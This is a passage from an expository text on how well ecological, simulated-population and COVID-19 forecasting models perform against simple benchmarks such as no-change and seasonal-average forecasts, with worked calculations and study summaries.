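Apart from the vulture forecast and perhaps the last seasons of the penguin contest, these comparisons used records that already existed when the researchers chose their methods. In the stricter NEON Ecological Forecasting Challenge, participants forecast measurements that the National Ecological Observatory Network, a group of monitoring sites across the United States, has not yet made. According to the Ecological Forecasting Initiative's *EFI Year in Review* (2026), the challenge has matched over 93 million forecasts with observations at 81 sites since 2021.

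The Ecological Forecasting Initiative's *EFI RCN NEON Ecological Forecast Challenge* page includes animal counts among its targets, with weekly forecasts of ticks at nine sites and of beetle numbers. The most detailed comparisons with simple benchmarks, however, are for lakes. Olsson, Carey and colleagues evaluated a year of forecasts for seven lakes, up to 30 days ahead, in *What can we learn from 100,000 freshwater forecasts* (2025).

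One benchmark was the no-change forecast, and another was the average for the same day of the year in earlier years, which suits a variable with strong seasons. Over the whole period, 10 of the 29 models for water temperature and 6 of the 15 models for dissolved oxygen beat the day-of-year average. Most of the lake models therefore did worse than an average that anyone could calculate from past values. The 2014 results for animal populations were similar.

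Different models did best for the lakes. The three best temperature models were process-based, meaning they calculated water temperature from the heat entering and leaving the lake. Modeling this mechanism helped, since four of the eight process-based models beat the day-of-year average, compared with only one of the 13 purely statistical models. All three machine-learning models also beat that average.

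Two advantages probably explain the difference from animal counts. Physicists know the equations for heat exchange well, so modelers have less to estimate from the record. Forecasts are also available for the weather, the main cause of future changes, and nine of the ten successful temperature models used air temperature. An ecologist who forecasts bird numbers five years ahead has no comparable forecast of food, disease or hard winters.

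The results also depended on how far ahead the models forecast. For the first three days, the no-change forecast was the best simple benchmark and beat three of the ten successful models. The best physical model was the most accurate entry for the first 16 days. On average, though, the successful models became less accurate than the day-of-year average between 15 and 25 days ahead, possibly because the weather forecasts were by then too inaccurate. Only one, a machine-learning model, beat that average for all 30 days.

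The successful models had the largest advantage at lakes where 2023 was unlike earlier years. Two lakes were much warmer than usual in May and June, so the day-of-year average did badly there, while models that used current weather forecasts could follow the change. Olsson and colleagues found that at lakes where temperatures stayed close to historical values, even the best models had an advantage for at most about 12 days.

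## Simulated populations: the true model is known and still loses

When a model forecasts real counts, such as the wild-animal records, worse than a random walk does, its equation may be wrong, or the equation may be right but its parameters badly estimated. It is seldom possible to tell which from real data. In a simulation, the researcher generates counts from a chosen equation and then fits the same equation to them, so a wrong equation cannot explain a loss. The true model can still lose to the random walk, and in the simplest case a short calculation shows when.

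### The cost of estimating a true trend

Suppose the logarithm of a population follows a random walk with a true trend of m per year and yearly disturbances with standard deviation s. A forecaster has a record of n yearly changes and wants to forecast h years ahead.

Ignoring the trend adds (hm)² to the expected squared error, as before. The alternative is to estimate the trend as the average of the n changes. That estimate has a variance of s²/n, and projecting it h years ahead adds h²s²/n. The future disturbances add hs² to either forecast, so the expected squared errors are

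no change: hs² + h²m²

random walk with estimated drift: hs² + h²s²/n

The drift forecast has the smaller error only if m is larger than s/√n. With n = 24 and s = 0.2, meaning that good and bad years differ from the trend by about 20 percent, the threshold is 0.2/√24, or about 0.041, so the forecaster should ignore a true trend below about 4 percent a year.

The horizon h does not appear in this limit because the error from estimating the trend grows with the horizon as fast as the change the trend produces. Longer horizons seemed to favour growth models because they make a known trend more valuable, but here the trend has to be estimated. The table gives root mean squared errors on the logarithmic scale for a true trend of 3 percent.

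| Forecast | 1 year ahead | 10 years ahead | 25 years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| True trend known | 0.200 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| No change | 0.202 | 0.70 | 1.25 |
| Trend estimated from 24 changes | 0.204 | 0.75 | 1.43 |

A population growing at 3 percent a year typically doubles in less than 25 years, but a forecaster with 25 past counts does better on average by predicting no growth.

A longer record makes smaller trends worth estimating, but only slowly. With s = 0.2, a trend of 5 percent is worth estimating after 16 yearly changes, one of 2 percent after 100, and one of 1 percent after 400. Few animal populations have records of a century or more, and trends rarely stay constant for that long.

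The United States before 1910 was an easy case by this standard, because its growth varied so little that the limit was only about 1.4 percent a decade. Extending that growth to 1950 still gave a less accurate forecast than assuming no change, because the formula covers only a constant trend, and a changing trend adds more error.

### When to leave out a true cause

The same reasoning applies to any cause that a model might include. Shmueli gives the general condition for linear models, taken from Wu, Harris and McAuley (2007), in *The Use of Simplified or Misspecified Models*. A model that leaves out q true causes predicts better than the complete one if

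qσ² > β₂ᵀX₂ᵀ(I − H₁)X₂β₂

Here σ² is the variance of the noise, β₂ contains the true effects of the missing causes, and X₂ contains their recorded values. The factor I − H₁ removes what the remaining variables can account for. The right-hand side is the part of the missing causes' contribution to the record that the smaller model cannot fit, squared and summed over all observations. For a single constant trend it equals nm², so the condition becomes s² > nm², the same limit as before.

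Crowding is another cause that a forecaster can leave out. Its term in the Ricker model is −(r/K)N, and without it the model is a random walk with drift. By the condition above, the simpler forecast of the next change is better when

s² > (r/K)² × (sum of squared deviations of N from its average)

A population with r = 0.5 and K = 1,000 that starts with 10 animals has about 10, 16, 27, 44 and 70 animals at the start of its first five years. The right-hand side is then about 0.0006, and its square root is 0.024. If good and bad years change growth by more than about 2.4 percent, the forecaster should leave out the crowding term, although crowding really does slow this population. If the same population fluctuates around its ceiling for 24 years with s = 0.2, its numbers vary by more than 200 animals in either direction. The right-hand side is then several times s², and the crowding term improves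 the forecast. (The condition holds only approximately here, because the population sizes in the formula themselves depend on earlier disturbances.)

The example has noisy data, weak effects, few observations and a narrow range in the missing variable, all of which Shmueli lists as favourable to the smaller model. The only other circumstance on Shmueli's list is strong correlation between the predictors. Suppose a herd grows while its pasture shrinks, with a correlation of 0.9 between herd size and lost pasture. Most of the effect of lost pasture then looks like an effect of herd size. Only 1 − 0.9², or 19 percent, of the variation in pasture is independent of the herd, so the effect of pasture has to be 2.3 times as strong as it would with uncorrelated predictors before it is worth estimating separately. Leaving pasture out works only as long as the two continue to move together. If the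 herd shrinks and the pasture does not recover, the smaller model will forecast badly.

*Estimation in moderately misspecified models* (Hjort, 2026) extends the result beyond linear models. It compares a narrow model with a wider, true model that has one more parameter. One example is a straight line fitted to a slightly curved relationship. In large samples, the narrow model gives more precise estimates than the true one when the truth lies within a "tolerance radius" of the narrow model. The radius is the same whatever quantity one estimates. It equals the standard error of the extra parameter in the wide model, which for the trend is s/√n. The radius shrinks as data accumulate, so any fixed error in the narrow model eventually exceeds it.

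These limits are hard to use because they depend on the true effect, which the forecaster doesn't know. Wu and colleagues propose a strategy based on confidence intervals and hypothesis tests, and they also point out how difficult the decision is. In the trend example, if the true trend is 3 percent, the estimate will exceed the limit of 4 percent in about four records out of ten, and the forecaster will wrongly include the trend. A stricter rule is to include only statistically significant trends, which here means estimates above about 8 percent. But a true trend of 6 percent, which is worth including, will fail that test in about seven records out of ten.

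The forecaster can also include part of the estimated trend. In *How useful is a wrong model?*, Hector (2026) derives the best mixture of noisy observations and a fitted line that is slightly wrong. The weight on the line increases with the noise relative to the line's average squared bias, so the same wrong model is more useful when the data are noisier, and it always receives some weight. With the best weight, the mixture has a smaller expected squared error than either the observations or the line alone.

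The algebra carries over to the trend. The best forecast multiplies the estimated trend by

m² / (m² + s²/n)

For a true trend of 3 percent, this weight is 0.35, and the error ten years ahead falls to 0.68, compared with 0.70 for the no-change forecast and 0.75 for the forecast that uses the full estimated trend. The gain is small, and the weight again depends on the unknown m. A forecaster who substitutes the estimated trend for m will usually give the estimate too much weight, because its square also includes estimation error and, in this example, is on average almost three times the true m².

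Having to estimate the parameters does not always make forecasts this much worse. In *Incorporating non-linear mechanistic dynamics into spatio-temporal models via the SPDE approach*, the fitted logistic model gave a ceiling of 953 for simulated data with a true ceiling of 1,000. The interval was wide, from 693 to 1,308, and the estimated growth rate was 0.54 instead of 0.8. Still, the rival models gave very uncertain growth rates and slightly overestimated the ceiling, so they predicted too many animals. The spatial data probably helped. When a population spreads through an area, some places are crowded while others are almost empty, so a few years of counts can contain information about both r and K.

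### A logistic population that never settles

In the examples so far, a small error in a parameter or a count leads to a moderate error in the forecast. Chaotic populations behave differently, and the logistic model itself can become chaotic if reproduction happens in separate generations. The equation for this case, the logistic map, is

N(t + 1) = rN(t)(1 − N(t)/K)

The letters r and K have slightly different meanings here. A small population multiplies by r each generation, so r = 1 means no growth. K is the size at which crowding leaves no offspring. Growth stops at a lower level, K(1 − 1/r), which corresponds to the ceiling of the ordinary logistic.

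With r = 3.7 and K = 1,000, a population of about 730 animals would stay the same size. Near that level, each generation multiplies the gap between the population and the level by 2 − r, or −1.7. A population 10 animals above the level falls to about 17 below it, then rises to about 29 above it. When r is between 1 and 3, the factor 2 − r lies between −1 and 1, so the gap shrinks and the population settles. Above 3, the population first repeats a cycle, such as alternating high and low generations. From about 3.57 it can become chaotic, meaning it never repeats and small differences in the starting population grow.

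At r = 3.7, the equation eventually keeps the population between about 257 and 925 animals. The table shows two populations that follow the same equation but start 10 animals apart.

| Generation | Start at 400 | Start at 410 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400 | 410 |
| 1 | 888 | 895 |
| 2 | 368 | 348 |
| 3 | 861 | 839 |
| 4 | 444 | 500 |
| 5 | 913 | 925 |
| 6 | 293 | 257 |
| 7 | 766 | 706 |
| 8 | 664 | 768 |
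| 9 | 826 | 659 |
| 10 | 532 | 831 |

The populations differ by 12 animals after five generations and by 299 after ten. A forecaster who knew r and K exactly but miscounted the first generation by 2.5 percent would therefore have a forecast that was useful for about five generations but useless for the tenth.

### The true equation against model-free methods

In 2013 the ecologists Charles Perretti, Stephan Munch and George Sugihara generated data from four chaotic population models, including the logistic map. They fitted the true equations to the data by a standard method, but the fitted equations forecast worse than "model-free" methods, which assume no population equation. One of these methods, state-space reconstruction, forecasts from similar stretches in the past, as Simplex does. Perretti and his colleagues concluded that flexible, model-free methods might be the most promising approach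 for ecological forecasting in general.

In *Does "model-free" forecasting really outperform the "true" model?*, Hartig and Dormann (2013) examined the logistic part of this result. They simulated 50 data sets of 100 generations each with r = 3.7. Process noise was about half a percent per generation, but observation error was 0.2 on the logarithmic scale, so a typical count was wrong by about 20 percent. They used the first 50 counts of each series for fitting and the last 50 generations for testing.

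The standard method estimates the parameters, the true population sizes and the counting errors together from the whole series. Hartig and Dormann confirmed that it failed. It underestimated r, often by enough that the fitted population settled down. In a second set of simulations, with r between 3.2 and 3.9, the bias appeared as soon as r entered the chaotic range.

The cause is the rapid divergence in the table above. Unless the starting value and the parameters are almost exactly right, a path calculated with r = 3.7 soon stops following the counts, so the true equation seems to fit badly over 50 generations. An equation with a lower r gives a path that stays near the average of the series. This path never reproduces the swings, but it also doesn't predict a peak when the population is in a trough. The fitting method therefore selects the lower r and treats the remaining swings as counting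 errors, so it overestimates the size of those errors.

Hartig and Dormann used a remedy Pisarenko and Sornette proposed in 2004. They cut the 50 counts into ten segments of five and let each segment start from its own unknown population size. Similar paths diverge little in five generations, so the correct r no longer appears to fit worse than one that produces a steadier population. The estimates of r became nearly unbiased. The resulting forecasts were only slightly less accurate than those made with the true parameters, and over short horizons their errors were smaller than those Perretti and his colleagues had reported for the model-free methods. Each fit took 300,000 simulation steps, compared with five million for the standard method.

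This is good evidence that the fitting method, not the logistic equation, caused the loss over short horizons. It is weaker evidence that the true model beats model-free methods, because Hartig and Dormann did not run those methods on their own data. They also tested only one of the four population models and conjectured that the remedy would work for the others.

The restored accuracy also depends on starting each forecast from the true population size. Hartig and Dormann did this, following the original procedure, but an ecologist in the field doesn't know the true size. Suppose there are 800 animals and the ecologist counts 960, which is 20 percent too high. The true equation gives 592 animals for the next generation when started from 800, but 142 when started from 960. Combining several counts could reduce this error but not remove it.

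### Why the average wins in the long run

Even with the true parameters and a perfect starting count, the chaotic model eventually forecasts worse than the average of the series. Hartig and Dormann explain this with the rule for adding variances. If the population has standard deviation σ, always predicting its average gives errors with standard deviation σ. Far enough ahead, the path calculated from the true equation varies as much as the population does, but tiny process noise has made the two unrelated. The model's error is then the difference between two unrelated quantities, each with variance σ², so its variance is 2σ². Its standard deviation is √2 σ, which is 41 percent larger than when predicting the average.

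The standard method's biased estimates forecast worse than the true parameters over short horizons but better over long ones, because the calm population they predict stays close to the average. Comparing forecasts only at a long horizon would therefore favour the wrong value of r.

The true equation has this disadvantage only when the forecaster reports a single path. The forecaster can instead calculate many paths, with slightly different starting values and random disturbances, and report their average. Over short horizons the paths agree, and the forecast follows the next swing. Over long horizons they scatter, and their average approaches the series average, with an error of σ. Used this way, the true equation has an expected squared error no larger than the plain average's at any horizon. The average path will look unrealistically smooth, which matters only to someone who wants to see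 what the population might do, such as how deep its next trough could be.

The no-change forecast has the same long-run problem as the single path. In a stationary series, which keeps the same average and spread over time, today's count eventually has no connection with the future one, so the error of the no-change forecast also tends to √2σ. At shorter horizons its error variance is

2σ²(1 − ρ)

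where ρ is the correlation between today's population and the population at the forecast date. It is smaller than σ² only if ρ is above one half. For a population that returns slowly to its ceiling, with 90 percent of the gap remaining after each year, the no-change forecast is better than the average for six years. If half the gap remains, the two are equal after one year, and from the second year the average is better.

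The average is thus the stronger benchmark for a stationary series except at short horizons, and for the logistic map it is stronger even one generation ahead. The population that starts at 400 in the table has a standard deviation of about 220 animals, but the no-change forecast has a root mean squared error of about 430 because the population usually swings from high to low. A model could easily beat the no-change forecast on such data and still do worse than the average. For a steadily growing population, however, the average of past counts would be a poor benchmark because it lies far below the present population.

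### Fitting the logistic to a different equation

In a brief rejoinder, Perretti, Munch and Sugihara (2013), in *The "true model" myth*, accepted that the segment method can work for the logistic map. They objected that ecologists never know the true equation, so the useful test is how well the method works with an equation that is only approximately right. They generated data from the theta-logistic model,

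N(t + 1) = rN(t)(1 − (N(t)/K)^θ)

with r = 1.8 and θ = 4, and fitted the ordinary logistic map, in which θ = 1. This time there was no observation error. The fitted logistic consistently underestimated the instability of the population and often described it as stable when it was chaotic. State-space reconstruction forecast substantially better, although the usual diagnostics gave no warning that the fit had gone wrong.

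The two equations show why the logistic map was too stable. With θ = 4, crowding has little effect until the population is large. At half of K, it lowers the multiplication factor by 6 percent, compared with 50 percent in the logistic map. The theta-logistic population therefore grows at almost full speed until it is close to the level where growth stops, and then far overshoots it. Each generation multiplies a small gap from that level by −2.2. To match this, the logistic map would need r = 4.2, but above r = 4 it can produce a population larger than K, followed by a negative one. With r = 1.8, the true value for small populations, the logistic map settles at a steady level. No value of r can reproduce both the moderate growth of small populations and the strong reaction of large ones.

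Perretti and colleagues regarded the logistic as a reasonable approximation because it differs from the true equation in only one parameter. That seems too generous, since this parameter completely changes the population's stability. Their result shows that an approximate equation can lose badly even with perfect counts, but one pair of equations is little evidence of how often this happens. The result also concerns a different claim from the original paper's, which was about the correct model.

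*Interpretable, non-mechanistic forecasting using empirical dynamic modeling and interactive visualization* still makes the original claim that a well-tuned model-free method may outperform even the correct mechanistic model. That is true of the standard fits to chaotic data, but Hartig and Dormann's remedy removed most of the problem for the logistic map over short horizons.

A later reply, *Why preferring parametric forecasting to nonparametric methods?*, uses the theta-logistic example to defend fitted equations. It argues that a forecaster can detect both the biased estimates and the wrong equation by simulating new data from the fitted model and comparing them with the real counts. If the simulated population settles down while the real one keeps swinging, something is wrong with the fitted model. The diagnostics in the rejoinder instead indicate whether the fitting algorithm has settled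 on an answer. If the model passes the simulation check, further simulations can show how large its forecast errors are likely to be.

Anyone can test a model-free method on held-out counts, as Perretti and colleagues point out, so the reply's further objection that model-free forecasts have unknown reliability goes too far. The test requires a record long enough to spare some counts, though, and it measures reliability only under past conditions.

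### How much data the rivals need

*Hybrid Modeling and Prediction of Dynamical Systems* (2017) explains that model-free methods forecast poorly from short records because the past then contains few stretches similar to the present. The problem gets worse with more interacting variables, since a close match has to agree on all of them. The paper therefore proposes combining a mechanistic model with model-free forecasting. A yearly animal survey would take half a century to collect 50 counts, so its record may be too short for either approach on its own.

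With suitable data, flexible methods can forecast chaotic systems well without using their equations. *Model scale versus domain knowledge in statistical forecasting of chaotic systems* (2023) compared 24 forecasting methods on 135 chaotic systems. Large neural networks designed for time series were the most accurate across many systems and horizons, and the naive benchmarks did poorly, as expected. Because the data came from known mathematical systems, the result is weak evidence about short, error-prone series of population counts.

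In another study, the mechanistic models usually forecast better. *Turning mechanistic models into forecasters by using machine learning* (2026) let the parameters of known equations change over time, so the forecaster need not assume that past growth rates still apply. For a consumer population and the resource it feeds on, the average forecast errors were 3.9 and 5.4 percent. At every noise level, the errors of a neural network and a method that combines many decision trees were roughly three to five times as large. In one of the paper's comparisons, however, the neural network beat the mechanistic models, with an error of only about 2.2 percent. On data from a standard epidemic model, which divides people into susceptible, infected and recovered, the version with changing parameters had errors of about 10 percent, and the purely data-driven methods did notably worse.

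## Epidemic curves: logistic and mechanistic forecasts of COVID-19

Unlike a modeller running a simulation, who knows the true equation, epidemiologists know only part of the equation for an epidemic. They understand how an infection passes from person to person, but they don't know how people will behave. During the COVID-19 pandemic, dozens of teams published forecasts every week and, as in the NEON challenge, they did so before anyone knew the outcome.

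### Why an epidemic wave looks logistic

The standard mechanistic model of an epidemic is a compartment model. It divides a population of P people into susceptible (S), infected (I) and recovered (R), and calculates how people move between these groups:

dS/dt = −βSI/P

dI/dt = βSI/P − γI

dR/dt = γI

Here β is the rate at which an infected person infects others when everyone else is susceptible, and 1/γ is the average length of an infection. The ratio β/γ is the basic reproduction number, R₀, the average number of people one infected person infects at the start of the epidemic.

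If nobody recovered, the number of infected people would equal the number of cases so far, C, and S would be P − C. Cumulative cases would then grow at the rate βC(1 − C/P), which is the logistic equation with the whole population as its ceiling.

With recovery, the wave ends while some people are still susceptible. Dividing the first equation by the third gives S = P·e^(−R₀R/P). In a mild epidemic, the first three terms of the exponential's series approximate it well enough, and the number of recovered people then follows a logistic curve with growth rate β − γ and ceiling 2P(R₀ − 1)/R₀². For R₀ = 1.2, this ceiling is 28 percent of the population, close to the full model's 31 percent. For R₀ = 2.4, it is 49 percent, compared with 88 percent in the full model. Cumulative cases still follow an S-shaped curve, but it is no longer logistic.

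Fitting a logistic curve to case counts doesn't involve any of these equations. The fitted ceiling K represents whatever ends the wave, which may have little to do with population size. Chowell, Simonsen and colleagues (2014), in *Is West Africa Approaching a Catastrophic Phase*, fitted the logistic equation to 26 cumulative counts of Ebola cases in Liberia. They estimated R₀ at 2.4, but the ceiling was only about 5,000 cases, or 0.1 percent of the population. The epidemic was slowing long before susceptible people became scarce, probably because people avoided contact, isolated patients and changed their funeral practices.

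A mechanistic model by Joseph Lewnard and colleagues had missed this slowdown. It projected that, without further measures, 27 percent of people in greater Monrovia would catch Ebola. Chowell and colleagues suggest that six parameters were too many to estimate from ten observations. The logistic forecast was much closer, although its ceiling was too low, as in many early fits. Liberia eventually reported more than 10,000 cases, far above 5,445, the upper end of the forecast's 95 percent interval.

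### Logistic forecasts for 251 regions

In *Predictive accuracy of a hierarchical logistic model of cumulative SARS-CoV-2 case growth*, Kriston (2020) tested logistic forecasts of COVID-19 on a much larger scale, using cumulative confirmed cases in 251 countries and regions up to 29 March 2020. Half the regions had at most 25 days of data and at most 139 cases.

The curve had five parameters: the starting count, the final count, the speed of growth, roughly when growth began to slow, and the asymmetry between the two halves of the S. Like the joint fits to Swedish birds, the model was hierarchical and pulled each region's parameters towards the average. Kriston compared the forecasts with the totals reported two weeks, one month and two months later.

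| Forecast for | Root mean squared error, as a factor | Mean absolute percentage error | More than three times too high | Less than a third of the actual total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 April | 2.5 | 109% | 7% of regions | 12% of regions |
| 29 April | 4.0 | 213% | 19% of regions | 20% of regions |
| 29 May | 7.1 | 425% | 20% of regions | 29% of regions |

Overestimates and underestimates roughly balanced, but after two months almost half of the forecasts were wrong by more than a factor of three. The total in Bangladesh was about 440 times the forecast, and the total in Belarus about 110 times. The forecast for Austria was four times too high. Kriston attributes such errors mainly to the assumption that control measures would be similarly timed and similarly effective everywhere. Austria, for example, had stopped its first wave unusually well.

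Kriston nevertheless describes the accuracy as very high in nearly all regions at two weeks and notable in most at two months. This judgement rests partly on the coefficient of determination (R²), which was still 0.93 at two months. The 0.93 is weaker evidence than it seems because the calculation compared the logarithms of the counts with zero instead of with their average. For example, if the logarithms averaged 7 with a standard deviation of 2.5, forecasting 7 for every region would score 0.89.

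The forecasts were also worse because they continued the fitted curve instead of starting from the latest count. On the last day of the fitting data, that curve was already about a third too low in the median region.

Kriston did not compare the model with a simple rule. A no-change forecast would have been a weak benchmark, because for a running total of cases it assumes that nobody else will catch the disease. A fairer benchmark would have assumed that the daily number of new cases stays the same.

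### Running totals and new cases

Cumulative cases become easy to forecast once a wave is ending. Suppose they follow a logistic curve with a ceiling of 10,000 and a growth rate of 0.1 per day. Thirty days after the inflection point, the total is 9,526, with 437 new cases in the past week. A forecaster who expects 437 new cases in each of the next two weeks predicts a total of 10,400, which is only 5 percent too high. But the second week actually has 120 new cases, so the forecast for that week is 264 percent too high. A small percentage error in the total can therefore accompany a large one in new cases, which are what a hospital has to prepare for.

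Running totals also make a fitted model look too certain. If a clinic reports 50 cases too many in one week, every later total is 50 too high. Standard fitting methods assume that errors in successive totals are independent, so the smoothness of the totals leads them to understate the uncertainty.

King, Domenech de Cellès and colleagues (2015), in *Avoidable errors in the modelling of outbreaks of emerging pathogens*, measured this effect by simulating 500 outbreaks at each of three levels of counting error. They fitted a compartment model to the weekly cases and to the running totals. When they used running totals, intervals that should have contained the true R₀ 99 percent of the time contained it only about 25 percent of the time. The review *Mathematical modeling of the West Africa Ebola epidemic* reports a similar pattern in published Ebola models, where intervals for R₀ were about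 85 percent narrower in models that used running totals than in models that used counts for separate periods, such as weeks.

Kriston evaluated only the point forecasts, so the coverage of the model's intervals (how often they contained the actual total) is unknown. The simulations by King and colleagues give reason to suspect it would have been too low.

### Weekly forecasts against a baseline

In April 2020, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and a laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst set up the COVID-19 Forecast Hub to collect forecasts from many teams. The hub's baseline was a no-change forecast with a prediction interval based on the size of past changes.

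In *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*, Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022) evaluated forecasts of weekly deaths from April 2020 to October 2021 using the weighted interval score, which rewards narrow intervals but penalises those that miss the outcome. Over horizons of one to four weeks, 18 of 27 models scored better than the baseline. The best model, an ensemble of the teams' forecasts, had 39 percent less error than the baseline.

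Only 11 models beat the baseline one week ahead, but 19 did so four weeks ahead. The baseline's average error rose from 35.8 to 70.1 over the same horizons, almost exactly the doubling that the square-root rule gives for a random walk.

Most models' 95 percent prediction intervals were also too narrow. They contained fewer than 95 percent of the outcomes, and for three models fewer than 35 percent, compared with 88 percent for the baseline. The models tended to predict too few deaths when deaths were rising and too many when they were falling.

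New cases proved harder to forecast than deaths. Lopez, Cramer and colleagues (2024) found in *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* that only 7 of 22 teams beat the baseline for states, and 11 beat it nationally. Many of the people who will die in the next few weeks are already among the reported cases, but new cases have no equally good early signal.

The case forecasts were least reliable as the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves grew, when they would have been most useful. Their 95 percent intervals contained fewer than half of the outcomes in these periods. The baseline predicted no growth, yet it scored better than most teams because its intervals were wider. The CDC stopped posting case forecasts in December 2021.

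### What the better models had in common

The hub's evaluation of deaths mainly covered forecasts up to four weeks ahead. *Enhancing long-term forecasting* (Rahmandad, Xu and Ghaffarzadegan, 2022) compared 490,210 forecasts of weekly deaths, made up to 20 weeks ahead by 61 of the hub's models, with a no-change forecast.

At short horizons, statistical models and ensembles were more accurate than compartment models that did not restart from the latest data. Beyond four or five weeks, they were less accurate. Compartment models that did restart, which Rahmandad and colleagues call state-resetting, were the most accurate group on average at both short and long horizons. Many models beat the constant forecast at medium and long horizons, and the best ones beat it at every horizon, but their advantage stopped growing after about 12 weeks.

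These are correlations. Only about 9 percent of the modelling groups used state-resetting, and those groups may simply have been more skilled. A closer look at the more accurate mechanistic models suggested that how they predicted changes in behaviour also mattered. One of them, from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, assumed that a state would impose restrictions when projected deaths passed 8 per million people a day.

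Rahmandad and colleagues tested these ideas with a small model of their own, SEIRb. It adds a group of people who are infected but not yet infectious, and lets the transmission rate depend on recent deaths:

β = β₀w / (1 + αf)^γ

In this equation, f is the perceived risk, a delayed measure of deaths per person, and w is the seasonal effect. The parameters α and γ determine how strongly people react (γ is no longer the recovery rate). As deaths rise, people take more precautions and transmission falls. When deaths decline, people relax and a new wave can begin.

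SEIRb forecast about as well as the best models on the hub. Without the reaction to deaths, it did worse than most of them. Restarting from the latest data helped for about eight weeks, and the seasonal effect helped most at longer horizons. These comparisons are better evidence than the correlations because the versions differed in only one feature. But Rahmandad and colleagues built SEIRb after the events, and they acknowledge that hindsight probably helped them.

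The same reaction explains why the constant forecast did so well. If each infected person infects more than one other on average, deaths rise until people become careful. If the average is well below one, the danger seems to pass and people meet more often again. Behaviour therefore pulls this average, the reproduction number, towards 1, where the number of new deaths stays the same.

Suppose each infected person infects 1.2 others and each round of infection takes five days. If growth continued, the number of new cases would multiply by 2.8 in four weeks. If precautions immediately bring the reproduction number down to 1, the constant forecast is exactly right, while a compartment model with an unchanged transmission rate predicts almost three times as many new cases as occur. So the constant forecast, which includes no mechanism, can come closer to the combined effect of infection and the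 precautions people take out of fear than a model that includes only infection.

### Fourteen models on synthetic outbreaks

The epidemics in the American states were not independent. In *Evaluation of respiratory disease hospitalisation forecasts using synthetic outbreak data*, Béchade, Lundh and Gerlee (2026) therefore generated 324 outbreaks with Covasim, a program that simulates individual people. They varied four characteristics of the disease and combined them with four patterns of mobility, such as seasonal changes and sudden lockdowns.

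Béchade and colleagues used 14 models to forecast the number of people in hospital 7 and 14 days ahead from earlier data on each outbreak. The baseline forecast was the average of the past seven days. Six of the models were versions of the compartment model with an added group for hospital patients. They then repeated the test on COVID-19 data from five countries in 2020. The table gives mean absolute percentage errors, leaving out the worst 5 percent of each model's forecasts.

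| Model | Synthetic, 7 days | Synthetic, 14 days | COVID-19, 7 days | COVID-19, 14 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven-day average | 55% | 100% | 26% | 38% |
| Exponential curve | 17% | 39% | 22% | 49% |
| Best of the six hospital compartment models | 24% | 47% | 18% | 31% |
| Models that beat the average | 11 of 13 | 8 of 13 | 10 of 13 | 1 of 13 |

On real data, only one compartment model beat the seven-day average at forecasting two weeks ahead. The median of all the models' forecasts did even better, with an error of 27 percent.

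The difference between synthetic and real outbreaks fits the behavioural explanation. In the simulations, mobility followed a pattern fixed in advance, so people did not become more careful when hospitals filled up, and an outbreak could grow or shrink for a long time, which suits an exponential curve. In real epidemics, people and governments reacted. Béchade and colleagues did not test this explanation, and five countries in one year are a small sample.

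The result also depends on the measure of accuracy. When Béchade and colleagues ranked the models separately for each 14-day forecast on the real data, 10 of the 13 had a better average rank than the seven-day average. A model can thus be closer than the baseline for most forecasts and still have a larger average error, because some of its forecasts are very wrong. These large errors may matter more to a hospital, since a single one can leave it short of beds.

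Knowing some of the true parameters helped surprisingly little. One compartment model used the simulation's actual recovery times, while another estimated them from the data. When forecasting the synthetic outbreaks two weeks ahead, the first had an average error of 50 percent and the second 54 percent, but the second had the better average rank for point forecasts. As in the evaluation by Rahmandad and colleagues, though, mechanistic models improved relative to the others at the longer horizon.

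### When the forecast changes the outcome

People react to deaths and possibly also to forecasts. Cramer and colleagues mention this feedback as one reason epidemics are hard to predict. As with the vultures in Spain, it also makes a forecast hard to judge afterwards.

Suppose 1,000 people would die if nobody published a forecast, and for every two deaths in a published forecast, people take precautions that prevent one. If the forecast is 1,000 deaths, 500 people die, so the forecast is double the actual number. If the forecast is 667 deaths, 667 people die, so the forecast is accurate, but 167 more people die than after the forecast of 1,000.

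This does not excuse every forecast that was too high. People may take precautions because of news of actual deaths or a government decision unrelated to the forecast. Crediting the forecast requires evidence that people acted because of it, such as the records of officials who received it. A reassuring forecast may also lead people to relax and so cause the wave it failed to predict. And people may ignore a forecaster who has exaggerated on purpose before.

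Some apparent failures were conditional projections rather than forecasts. In March 2020, Neil Ferguson and colleagues at Imperial College London projected about 2.2 million deaths in the United States if neither people nor governments did anything. That condition never held, so the lower number of deaths cannot show that the projection was wrong. Lewnard and colleagues' projection for Monrovia also assumed no measures beyond the existing ones. But that assumption was much closer to what was happening, and Chowell and colleagues note that the slowdown began before the larger international response, so the model's error is harder to attribute to the unmet condition.

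### Comparing interventions

*Comparing human and model-based forecasts of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* separates forecasts, which predict what will happen, from projections, which describe what could happen under stated assumptions. Governments need projections when they choose between measures. A no-change forecast is the same whether or not schools close, and a fitted logistic curve has no separate term for school closures because its ceiling combines the effects of everything that slows the epidemic.

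A compartment model can at least represent the choice. With R₀ = 1.5, the model at the start of this section predicts that 58 percent of the population will eventually catch the disease. If a measure reduces contacts by a tenth, R₀ falls to 1.35 and the share falls to 47 percent. Some errors matter less in such a comparison than in a forecast. If the modeller starts with twice the true number of infections, the predicted early case numbers will be about double what they should be, both with and without the measure, but their ratio will be right.

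The COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub, a sister project of the Forecast Hub, used models in this way. Its teams made projections several months ahead, usually for four scenarios that combined two levels of one uncertain factor, such as vaccine uptake, with two levels of another, such as the transmissibility of a new variant. Howerton, Contamin and colleagues report in *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response* (2023) that the projections helped the US government decide to recommend updated boosters for a wide range of ages in September 2022.

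Howerton and colleagues also compared the projections with a no-change forecast. The combined projections had 46 percent less error for cases, 39 percent less for hospital admissions and 58 percent less for deaths. This comparison favours the projections, because it includes only the scenarios and weeks that turned out closest to reality. New variants made the assumptions obsolete after 22 weeks on average. Even in the selected weeks, the projections showed an increase in only 24 percent of the periods in which numbers rose.

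A poor projection could still be useful. In 2021 the hub's teams misjudged the timing and size of the Delta wave, but Howerton and colleagues consider the teams' warning of a likely resurgence important. The warning was valuable because it gave the direction of the change, which a no-change forecast cannot do.

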